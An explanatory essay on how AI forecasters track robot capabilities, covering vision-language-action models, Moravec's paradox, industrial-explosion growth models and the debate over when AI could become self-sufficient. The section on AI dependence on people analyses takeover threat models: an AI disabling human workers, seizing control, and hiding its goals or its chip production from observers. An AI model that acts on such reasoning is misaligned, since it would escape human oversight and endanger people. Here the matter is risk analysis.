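# Tracking Robot Capabilities in AI Forecasting, and the Limits of Forecasters' Robotics Expertise

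## What does it mean to track robot progress, and who is asking for it?

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. AI forecasting is a separate and much younger activity. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on what AI systems will be able to do and how those abilities will affect the economy, states and human safety. Most of their evidence comes from software, such as test scores in mathematics or programming, or the computing power used to train a model. But several of their largest claims are about physical work. A factory that runs without people needs machines that can carry, fit, clean and repair things, and programming tests don't measure those abilities.

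Tracking robot progress means recording, at intervals and in comparable ways, which physical tasks robots complete, how reliably, in what surroundings, with how much human help, and at what cost. Even counting robots depends on a definition. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) includes any engineered physical object that can sense itself or the world and produce physical effects, so self-driving cars and drones qualify. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, excludes both. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows the federation for statistics but acknowledges room for disagreement.

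### Who or what controls the robot

The arm that spot-welds car bodies is the classic scripted robot. Engineers program a sequence of positions and the arm repeats it. It has sensors in its joints but often detects little around it, so if a door panel arrives a few inches out of place, the arm may weld in the wrong spot. In teleoperation, a human controls the robot from a distance. Surgical robots commonly work this way. The surgeon watches and decides each movement, the machine carries it out, and AI need not be involved.

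An autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts without a human controlling it. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a two-armed robot from the company Physical Intelligence that uses camera images to fold laundry. The paper also shows that the line between autonomy and human control can be unclear. For some unfamiliar jobs, such as toasting a bagel, a person coached the robot with one short instruction after another. The robot produced every movement itself, but the person had broken the job into steps. Anyone tracking robot progress has to ask how much of the deciding was human, because the finished video alone doesn't show it.

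Robots also differ in what they are built to do. Navigation means moving through a space safely without handling objects, as a warehouse cart does. Manipulation means handling objects, for example by grasping, inserting, folding or assembling them, so friction, weight and softness all matter. VerWey notes that industrial robots that handle boxes and car parts well fail badly with the soft, stretchy materials of textile manufacturing. Because navigation mostly involves avoiding contact, progress in one skill is weak evidence of progress in the other.

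A humanoid, a robot with a roughly human form, has to do both. By VerWey's figures, it needs 20 to 30 or more motors and costs $50,000 to $500,000, while an industrial arm needs six or seven motors and costs $20,000 to $150,000.

Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training data. It matters to forecasters because a robot that works only where it has been trained must be prepared again for each new job. Ai and colleagues tested their robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, using sequences of three to six instructions. They also had a robot fold a T-shirt, although the training data included no laundry folding by that type of robot. But they acknowledge that their training set is so broad that it is hard to say how new a given test instruction is. Outsiders usually cannot verify a claim of transfer because they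 do not know what the training data contained.

### From camera image to movement

The hope for wide transfer rests mainly on robot foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. The leading kind is the vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. In their review of the field, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) count a model as vision-language-action only if it generates the robot's control commands itself. This excludes language models that only choose from a list of ready-made skills, such as "grasp" or "open drawer".

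The name comes from *RT-2*, a 2023 paper in which Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind took models that could already answer questions about pictures and trained them to output robot movements as text. Each command consisted of eight whole numbers: one to signal that the task was over, three for the shift of the robot's hand, three for its rotation, and one for the opening of the gripper. Each number except the stop signal had 256 possible levels. If the hand can shift by up to 10 centimetres either way along one axis, each level covers a little under a millimetre, and a number near 128 means no shift along that axis. A model that can produce words can also produce these numbers, which the robot's software turns back into motion.

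This was slow. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ran on remote computers and issued one to three commands per second. Newer models mostly use a different method, flow matching, to generate movement. *KerColle* (2026), a study of how to run these models efficiently, calls it the dominant approach. In π0.7, which has about 5 billion parameters, the process works roughly as follows.

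1. Up to four cameras supply images, including a few frames from the preceding seconds. The robot also reports the positions of its joints.
2. A vision encoder converts the images into lists of numbers. A larger network, which had already learned from pictures and text before it met any robot data, combines them with the instruction, for example "pick up the peeler".
3. A smaller network, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a chunk of 50 movement steps. On most of the robots that is one second of motion.
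4. A conventional controller drives the motors toward those positions. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 steps, and then a new chunk, based on fresh images, takes over.

The model starts from random numbers because a task usually has several good solutions. A person may lift a cup by the handle or by the rim, and a model that averaged the two motions would close its gripper on nothing. Flow matching lets the model produce one of these motions instead. Replanning two or three times a second gives the robot a chance to correct itself when the cup slips.

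For forecasting, the most important question about such a model is which abilities it gains from internet data and which it does not. Web data helped RT-2 choose objects. It could work out that a rock would serve as an improvised hammer, though no robot demonstration had taught it that. But Brohan and colleagues stated that its physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data, which 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 goes further by recombining skills, for instance to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. These results come from the developer's own tests, and they are clearer evidence of new combinations of movements than of new movements.

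### Moravec's paradox

The gap between reasoning and moving is much older than these models. Moravec's paradox, named after the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec, is that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. Moravec (1991) describes its history in *The Universal Robot*. By 1965 computer programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. When Moravec wrote, his university had two desk-sized machines that played chess at grandmaster level, but robotics could still offer only a complex and unreliable device for moving the pieces.

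Moravec concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting." He gave an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and we are not very good at it. We don't notice how hard the older skills are because everyone has them. He roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving.

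For a forecaster, a machine's success at tasks people find difficult is a poor guide to its success at tasks they find trivial. Passing a hard mathematics exam does not bring a model closer to clearing a table. Physical tasks also make up a large amount of work. Moravec (2000) observed in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that if computers took over most information work, people would still do construction, repair, cleaning and transport.

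The paradox is not a law, though, and Moravec himself expected computer hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years. He was too optimistic about household utility robots, which Moravec (1998) admitted were the one big exception to the near-term projections he had published a decade earlier. The evolutionary account also doesn't explain why software now routinely recognizes faces, which is an ancient skill too. A plausible explanation is that people have put enormous numbers of labelled photographs online, while hardly anyone records the forces and joint angles involved in washing up.

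The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest robot datasets hold about a million episodes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an episode is a whole attempt at a task and contains many images and movements. Robot data is still scarce, though, and people often have to produce it by teleoperating robots, which is slow and expensive. Hardware also slows robotics more than it slows software. VerWey points out that batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than algorithms. If data is the main obstacle, the gap could close faster than evolutionary history would suggest, but better models will help less if the obstacle is hardware.

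### The forecasters, and a funder's request

A handful of organisations produce much of the AI forecasting that researchers and officials read. Epoch AI, a "data-first research nonprofit" according to its *Making sense of AI*, was begun by volunteers in 2021. It keeps databases on chips, training runs and data centres, and tests new models. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts AI capabilities and writes detailed scenarios of the coming years, beginning with *AI 2027*. Forethought, which published *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, researches how to navigate the transition to a world with AI far more capable than people. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, assembles panels of subject experts and skilled forecasters and develops methods for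 questions that are hard to forecast. Metaculus is an online platform that combines its users' probability estimates into a crowd forecast.

A database needs a measurement that someone has repeated, and a crowd forecasting question needs an outcome that a judge can settle. A scenario writer has to assume something about what robots can do in a given year, even if no one has measured it, and missing knowledge is easiest to overlook in scenarios.

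The explicit request for better tracking comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its 2026 research note *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* belongs to a series called "Blind Spots", on areas of AI safety that the funder considers underscoped, meaning that too few people have worked out what the questions are. The note opens with these:

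- How quickly are robots improving, and does the pattern of improvement point toward an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves at an accelerating rate?
- What would that mean for growth, for power and for competition between states?
- Do new routes to catastrophic harm open up as AI systems gain physical reach?

The note argues that the area matters partly because an AI system today would mostly have to go through people to get something done in the physical world, and the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. Capable robots would remove that obstacle. They are also a condition for self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could maintain themselves without human labour. The note adds that large parts of the physical economy still depend on labour, while discussion of AI and productivity concentrates on office work. Its last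 reason is that the field is moving quickly. Coefficient Giving's original text says the bottlenecks "look breakable", while the version it posted on the forum LessWrong says only that they "might be". The weaker wording is safer because VerWey finds that parts of the hardware supply chain are still in their infancy.

None of this shows that the subject is neglected, which the note argues separately. It says that good technical work on robots exists and is growing. But it describes one group as "almost entirely absent": people who take what roboticists are learning about capabilities, data and hardware and ask what it means for takeoff speed (how quickly AI progress and its effects accelerate once systems become very capable), self-sufficiency, national competitiveness and catastrophic risk. The note's open questions suggest what these people would study. Does progress in self-driving cars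 carry over to humanoids or military drones? Does a company need large numbers of robots in use to gather its training data, so that the market leader pulls further ahead? Why have the leading AI companies been slow to work on robotics?

The claim that this work is missing comes from a funder inviting applications to fill the gap, and it rests on what the funder's note calls a snapshot of existing work, not a systematic search. The claim looks too strong for national competitiveness, because VerWey compares countries by research output, patents, investment and control of key components, and the note's own reading list includes a comparison of the United States and China. It is more persuasive for takeoff speed and self-sufficiency, where the note relies on arguments by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, and by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, about what would happen if robots could replace most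 human labour. How close robots are to doing so is a separate question that takes knowledge of robotics to answer.

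## Why might robots make the physical economy grow much faster?

To make more steel, houses or electricity, a country needs more machines and more people to work them. It can build machines quickly, but its workforce grows slowly. If robots could do the workers' jobs, factories could produce the workers as well as the machines, and each round of production would make the next one larger. This is the argument for an industrial explosion, which Davidson and Hadshar (2025) set out in three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought research note they describe as rough. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the subject gets about 1% of the attention given to the intelligence explosion, the similar loop in which AI systems improve AI.

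Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial loop to start later than the software one and to run more slowly. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research, and data about them is expensive to gather. By their figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. Robots also take longer to copy than software. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but even after someone designs a perfect humanoid, factories will need years to build millions of them.

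### From directed workers to robot factories

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, with AI guiding them. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone and get advice in real time, while the same AI improves the factory's processes and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. Bringing average workers close to the level of the best would roughly double output, since the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the mean in studies within firms. Running every firm like the top firms would triple output. Office workers whose jobs AI has taken over could then move into manual work, doubling output again. Together these gains multiply output by 12, which they round to about tenfold. According to the forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, this could happen within a few years.

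A tenfold gain looks too high. Top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers, so the first two factors overlap. Davidson and Hadshar reduce the firm factor because AI cannot quickly improve a firm's equipment, but the same problem affects the third factor. Doubling the number of people using the same machines won't double output unless the machines were idle for part of the day. A gain of a few times is easier to defend. Whatever its size, the gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

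Growth starts to feed on itself in the second stage, when robots and other machines replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar picture a network of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, so the network can reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. Many of the first robots may be humanoids, because most equipment suits human bodies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect other shapes to be more efficient later.

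They measure the speed of this stage by how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. To estimate how fast self-reproducing robots could double, they imagine humanoids that build everything, including their own factories, using today's physical technology and directed by plentiful AI. They give three reasons to favour the shorter end of the resulting range: people would help, existing factories could switch to making robots, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

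Their main text concludes that the first doubling might take on the order of a year, but an appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". Over a decade, doubling every year would multiply the number of robots by about 1,000, while doubling every three years would multiply it by about 10. The comparison with smartphones is also limited, because a small industry can double quickly by drawing steel, power and skilled people from a much larger economy, whereas a whole economy that doubles has to produce all of its own inputs.

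### Why later doublings might be shorter

If robot technology stood still, each doubling would take as long as the one before. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to improve through Wright's law, the observation that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative output doubles. If cost halves after every k doublings, after n doublings it falls to 2^(−n/k) of its starting level. When a robot takes half as much work to make, the same robots can make new ones twice as fast.

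Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy cost curve for robots, so they borrowed figures from other industries. The cost of computer hardware and similar goods halved with every 1 to 2.5 doublings of output. The figure was 2 to 10 doublings for energy technologies and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips, a famous exception, needed only 0.2. Davidson and Hadshar settled on one to five doublings for robots.

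To see how strong this effect is, suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and cost halves after every three doublings. The second doubling then takes 9.5 months, the third 7.6 and the fourth 6. The total time never reaches five years, no matter how many doublings follow. No real industry can double infinitely many times in five years, so something else must stop the process first.

Davidson and Hadshar look for that limit in energy. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots as efficient as a human body, which uses about 100 watts, there could be about 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids that had been made when they wrote, or about 30 doublings away. If the doubling time starts at one year, it falls by then to a few hours under their middle estimate, a few days under their conservative one, and less than a second under their aggressive one. The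 last figure is absurd, which shows how far the method extrapolates beyond its data. They acknowledge that factories or infrastructure might get cheaper more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

Another problem with the extrapolation is that output in the industries behind these curves usually took years to double, which gave engineers time to redesign the product. The data cannot show that the same learning would happen if output doubled in a few weeks. Very capable AI might learn more from each robot it builds, but that could produce a single jump in efficiency, after which costs would fall at the old pace.

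The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the scale of atoms. Davidson and Hadshar expect it because smaller things are faster to build. Some bacteria double in hours, and fruit flies, which have brains and so can do more complicated things, double in days under good conditions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that these cases prove physical things can double very fast, but calls the analogy weak evidence on its own. It recommends engineering estimates of how long specified AI systems would need to develop a specific technology. The case for the second stage doesn't depend on the third, because doubling in about a year requires no atomic-scale machines.

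### What the accounts of American industry imply

The best evidence for the yearly figure comes from statistics on existing industry. In a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder asks how fast today's factories, mines and power plants could reproduce themselves if labour were no constraint. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the funder that asked for better tracking of robots. He also wrote a shorter account for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work humans can do.

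Binder starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. One entry, for instance, gives the value of the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars. He combines the 2017 tables, divided into 398 industries, with figures on the machines and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. Binder notes that the method's inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

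The principle is easiest to see with a single industry that makes only machines. Let f be the yearly output per unit of capital, s the share of output that goes back into new capital, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. The capital then grows at the rate

g = sf − d

and doubles in ln 2 / g years, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Take these invented numbers: f = 1, so that the machines produce their own value in a year, s = 0.9 and d = 0.1. Growth is 0.8 a year and the doubling time is about 0.87 years. If people consume half the output, s is 0.5, growth falls to 0.4 and the doubling time is about 1.7 years.

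Labour doesn't appear in the formula, and the whole argument depends on this. Today a firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone soon has machines standing idle, so f falls as capital grows. If robots could operate every new machine, f could stay constant. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* disputes projections built on growth models of this kind. It still predicts that AI will sharply speed up scientific and technological progress, but its growth forecasts differ from the explosive ones by orders of magnitude.

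Binder does the same sum for all 398 industries at once. Let x be the list of their outputs. Each industry must produce enough for the inputs other industries use up (Ax), for the replacement of worn-out capital (Dx), and for the new capital that growth at rate g requires (gBx). He solves

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

for the mix of industries that allows the highest g, known as the Von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann. In the first version labour is free, nobody consumes anything, and plants run as intensively as they do now. The answer is 0.61 a year, or a doubling in 1.1 years. Binder then removes the simplifications one at a time. The doubling times below follow from his growth rates.

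| Added at each step | Doubling time in years, plants used as now | Doubling time in years, plants staffed around the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Industry must also build the robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining gets costlier and other energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

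The headline figure of one doubling a year therefore applies to an economy that reinvests everything. With consumption and delays included, a fairer estimate from the same model is one doubling every two to three years, which would still be extraordinary growth for a whole economy.

Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works almost without pause. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. In the fastest-growing economy, making robots takes up only 1.4% of output, while machinery rises from about 1% of output today to 17% and construction from about 5% to nearly 20%. The economy's doubling time depends far more on whether robots can do the work at all than on the cost of robots and computing. If both cost ten times as much as he assumes, it lengthens only to 2.1 years at current plant use.

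No country has an economy with that mix of industries, and shifting to it takes time. In the second part of the series, Binder models the shift from today's American economy while keeping consumption at its present level. Energy supply, the slowest of the essential sectors to grow, takes about four years to double the first time and about two years the second. The yearly doubling is therefore not a forecast for the first year after full automation.

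The third part goes in the other direction. With production methods redesigned for machines, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Much of the gain comes from dropping offices and other things that only human workers need, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and returning to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. Delays in putting capital to work matter more when growth is this fast. In his one-industry illustration, capital that would grow at rate a without delay grows at rate g, where g = a·e^(−gτ) and τ is the delay in years. A half-year delay cuts a growth rate of 0.6 to about 0.47, and a rate of 2 to about 1.1. Very short doubling times therefore require very fast construction as well as productive machines.

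All of this assumes full automation. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since Binder says explicitly that his first calculation concerns growth after automation, and he argues separately that general AI would also bring capable robots.

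### If people must still do some of the work

The main objection is that automation might stop short of 100%. Suppose each unit of output still needs 5% of the human labour it needs now, and the workforce stays the same size. Output can then grow at most 20-fold (1/0.05), however many robots the factories build. The limit would be 100-fold if 1% of the labour remained, and fivefold if 20% remained.

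If its output doubled every year, an economy would reach the fivefold ceiling in a little over two years, the 20-fold ceiling in a little over four and the 100-fold ceiling in under seven. After that, output could grow only as fast as people became more productive at the remaining tasks or found ways to automate them.

Binder uses the same arithmetic to defend his position. If people still had to do one task in 20, the economy would have room to grow 20-fold, and he argues that by then people will probably have worked out how to automate the rest. His argument about growth is strong because it shows that a few jobs that are hard to automate would not prevent an industrial explosion from starting, and an economy with 20 times today's physical output would already have changed the balance of power between states. His prediction that people will have worked out how to automate the rest is a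 guess, and those tasks may be the last ones left because they are the hardest.

The ceilings are also best cases, because they assume that every worker in the economy moves into the jobs that robots can't do. If half the workforce stays in teaching, care and other work that people prefer humans to do, the 5% case allows a tenfold rise instead of a 20-fold one. Workers who move would also need training. A former accountant might have to learn to splice cables in a cramped cabinet, for example, although the kind of AI direction Davidson and Hadshar describe might shorten the training.

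### Regulation, materials, energy and repairs

Governments could forbid or delay the factories. Binder expects regulation to slow deployment but thinks stopping it completely would be very hard, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer and better armed than those that did not. In his example, two countries start equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the other after two years.

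This is a better argument against a permanent worldwide ban than against long delays. A small permissive country with a sixteenth of a rival's industry needs four doublings to catch up. The construction times in the third part of Binder's series also leave out regulatory delay, so the fastest figures don't apply if permits for mines and power lines still take years.

Raw materials look like less of an obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's account, so even large increases in its costs would have little effect on overall growth. Copper is among the harder cases because its ore is getting poorer. The average ore mined was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now. An appendix to the first post estimates that mining copper would take about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times larger. Beyond that point, the ore might become so poor that extracting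 the metal takes a hundred times as much energy or more. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors and cables would be bulkier.

Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or used materials more efficiently. But people had decades to do this, and in an economy that doubles every year or two they would have to adjust much faster.

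Some shortages might also not show up in the tables. A reader of Binder's first post suggested that advanced chip factories could delay everything else because they have long lead times and very complex supply chains. Binder doubted it, since chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he said he had not investigated in detail and might be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector.

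Energy is a more serious constraint. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. With plants running around the clock, a fully electric economy would double in about 1.5 years on solar power and batteries, or 1.4 years on nuclear power, compared with 0.9 years on fossil fuels before any depletion. The solar figure assumes four hours of storage, which a reader called far too little, and Binder agreed.

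The fourth part of the series estimates how fast an energy supply can grow using energy payback time, the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. If solar panels have a payback time of one year and all their energy goes into making more panels, the supply can double in about eight months at best. Using any of the energy for something else lengthens the doubling time. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that no hard physical reason fixes the payback time at a year, since plants such as duckweed double much faster. The commenter accepted that the limit may hold for current solar technology, which matters for the first doublings.

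Machines wear out, which slows growth. In the invented example, raising d from 0.1 to 0.3 lengthens the doubling time from 0.87 years to about 1.2 when s is 0.9, and from 1.7 years to about 3.5 when s is 0.5. Wear therefore slows growth most in an economy that also consumes a lot. Binder includes wear, using rates that statisticians estimate from the ages at which firms retire their equipment.

Growth also depends on who does the repairs. The fifth part of the series puts installation, maintenance and repair tasks at about 6% of the labour. If people had to keep doing all of this work, output could grow at most roughly 17-fold. Binder replies that designers can make repairs easier for machines by letting a robot replace a failed module, which is then repaired on a bench elsewhere, an arrangement airlines and data centres already use. This works better for new plants than for the old equipment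 that the first doublings would depend on.

### The abilities a forecaster would have to track

An economy that only needs to reproduce its machines can do without robot waiters, babysitters or doctors. Binder uses a US database of occupations to break down the work such an economy does need. More than half of the tasks, mostly paperwork and coordination, would disappear or could be done remotely. Another 6% consist of operating machines such as cranes and trucks, and 8% of inspecting and measuring. The remaining 33% require movement and manual dexterity, which robots have to supply.

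Half of that manual work happens in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Robots there would have to pick jumbled parts out of a bin, fit them together and handle soft or floppy things. Binder names wire harness assembly as one clear exception to current automation, because no machine yet routes the cables in these bundles, which are used inside cars and machines, from end to end. About a third of the manual work is outdoors, where robots would have to move over rough ground, lay pipes and bolt steel in bad weather. The rest is mainly maintenance and repair, often in cramped spaces where technicians work by touch. Binder guesses that if we had to automate everything today, with AGI controlling the machines, we would fail at a few percent of the tasks. He admits that a rigorous answer would require grading the tasks one by one, from already demonstrated to truly hard. He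 has not done this for construction, but a forecaster who knows robotics could.

For each kind of work, the most important number is how much human time remains. Suppose a robot does what used to be an hour of human work, but a person spends three minutes helping it. Those three minutes are 5% of the original labour, and they bring back the 20-fold ceiling. Records of intervention rates are therefore direct evidence of how far an industrial explosion could go. Robot prices get far more publicity but affect Binder's result much less.

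Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview with the economist Phil Trammell, discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. A simple measure would be the number of human hours that go into each new robot or machine tool, including hours worked at the suppliers of parts, metal and power, because a robot factory with nobody on the floor can still depend on thousands of people elsewhere.

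## Why do robots matter for whether AI systems still need people?

An economy could grow 20-fold even if robots did only 95% of the work and people did the rest. Self-sufficient AI is a stricter standard because people can't be needed for anything essential. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that would carry on if every human suddenly died. In that case "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely." Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, published the definition in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

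The definition covers maintenance and growth. With hardware like today's, robots would have to repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To add more copies, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto the wafers, and build new data centres and power stations. As materials ran short, the AI systems would need to find substitutes, which would eventually require new science.

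AI systems would not meet the definition just by being able to do the work. If they could run robots that build power plants, but people still did that work, they might not be able to build and deploy the robots before the grid failed. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition because she expects companies to automate their own production as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years within the AI industry. That is more plausible for chip design, which is already done with software, than for mining or running electricity grids.

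### What dependence on people rules out

An AI system that disabled the people who run its power plants and chip factories would undermine itself. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, argued this in detail in an earlier post. People run the grid and replace its broken parts. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. If the chips in use were evenly spread in age and none were replaced, about a sixth of them would fail each year.

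A very capable system could learn to do all this itself, but AI Impacts argues that the system could not be confident in its skills without testing them, and that people would notice it running its own chip factory far more easily than lying about its goals. If Cotra is right that companies will race to automate chip production, though, the testing would happen as ordinary business and would not alarm anyone. One reader complained that the post overlooked obvious ways around the difficulties. The reader agreed that an AI system would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many.

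Coefficient Giving cites Cotra for the claim that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for "any durable AI takeover". Her post makes the narrower claim that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. She also considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Slow progress in robotics is therefore some reassurance about extinction, but much less about loss of control.

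Needing people gives an AI system a reason not to cause human extinction, but only if the system has long-term goals and judges its own position correctly. AI Impacts accepts that a system without long-term goals might destroy both people and itself, though such a system would also have less reason to seek power.

### Ten years or fifty

In 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening.

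Cotra's other forecasts show how much her view depends on AI's intelligence. Early in 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that there was a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that beats the world's leading expert in every domain. She thought self-sufficiency would most likely come through AI at roughly that expert-beating level. Together, these forecasts imply that if such an AI had appeared, it would have had up to a 50% chance of becoming self-sufficient by the end of the year. It would have had to rely on the 10,000 or so humanoid robots that manufacturers were producing and whatever other machines it could repurpose.

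A later post in Planned Obsolescence sets out the steps in between. Cotra grades automation in any sector by what would happen if the people were removed:

- At adequacy, machines alone can just barely produce something, where before they produced nothing.
- At parity, removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people would.
- At supremacy, output would rise if the people left.

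She applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power. Adequacy in production is close to self-sufficiency. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI would learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's systems need. She writes that automating production would then mainly require deploying the AI widely and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. Most of Lee's objections are about that last step.

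### Minds, bodies and repairs

Cotra starts by observing that thousands of humanoid robots already exist but aren't very useful, and she asks whether the problem is their bodies or their brains. She leans toward brains, which she thinks were also the problem for self-driving cars. Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so much of his disagreement with Cotra is about the robots' bodies.

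Lee doubts that today's humanoids come near the human body at balance or at handling objects. The human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely, and picking something up without crushing it takes the right force. Clara Collier, who interviewed Lee and Cotra, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors even to gather the right training data. She also gave the usual reply, that other sensors might compensate, as laser ranging does for cars. Cotra accepted that roboticists haven't settled the question.

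Durability is the stronger part of Lee's case. He says a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

For AI systems to be self-sufficient, robots would also have to do the repairs, so breakdowns would use up robot labour as well as raise costs. As an invented example, if a robot works 160 hours between breakdowns and each repair, including making the new part, takes other robots 40 hours, a quarter of all robot labour goes into repairs. If each repair takes 160 hours, no labour is left for power plants or chips.

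Cotra asked whether to simply extrapolate if good humanoid robots existed and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has started, but said that reliability is not. Self-driving software handled 99% of cases long before anyone could say when it would reach 99.99%. He expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

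That estimate is less pessimistic than it sounds, because even Lee's scale-up assumes very fast growth. If makers produced 10,000 humanoids in the first year and doubled output every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13, and a billion after about 17, ignoring any that wore out. For Cotra's ten years to be enough, production would have to grow even faster, around 10 million humanoids would have to suffice, or other machines would have to help a good deal.

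### Knowledge in chip factories and the last 1% of tasks

Lee also doubts that the AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this knowledge was learned on the job and never written down.

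Cotra answered that companies would train AI on this work because automating it would be profitable, and that more capable systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questioned whether it would be profitable, saying that most routine tasks in chip factories are probably automated already and that people are there to fix the machines. Cotra replied that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, so anything that helped build more factories would be valuable. Lee agreed that more factories would be valuable, but said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view on automating them.

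His thought experiment is good evidence against surviving a sudden loss of all the experts. It is less informative about a decade in which the experts are still working and companies pay to record what they know. Collier pointed out that companies have less incentive to do this further up the supply chain, because thousands of components go into the machines and few are worth their own training programme. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training, and she expects robots to learn physical tasks in a similar way.

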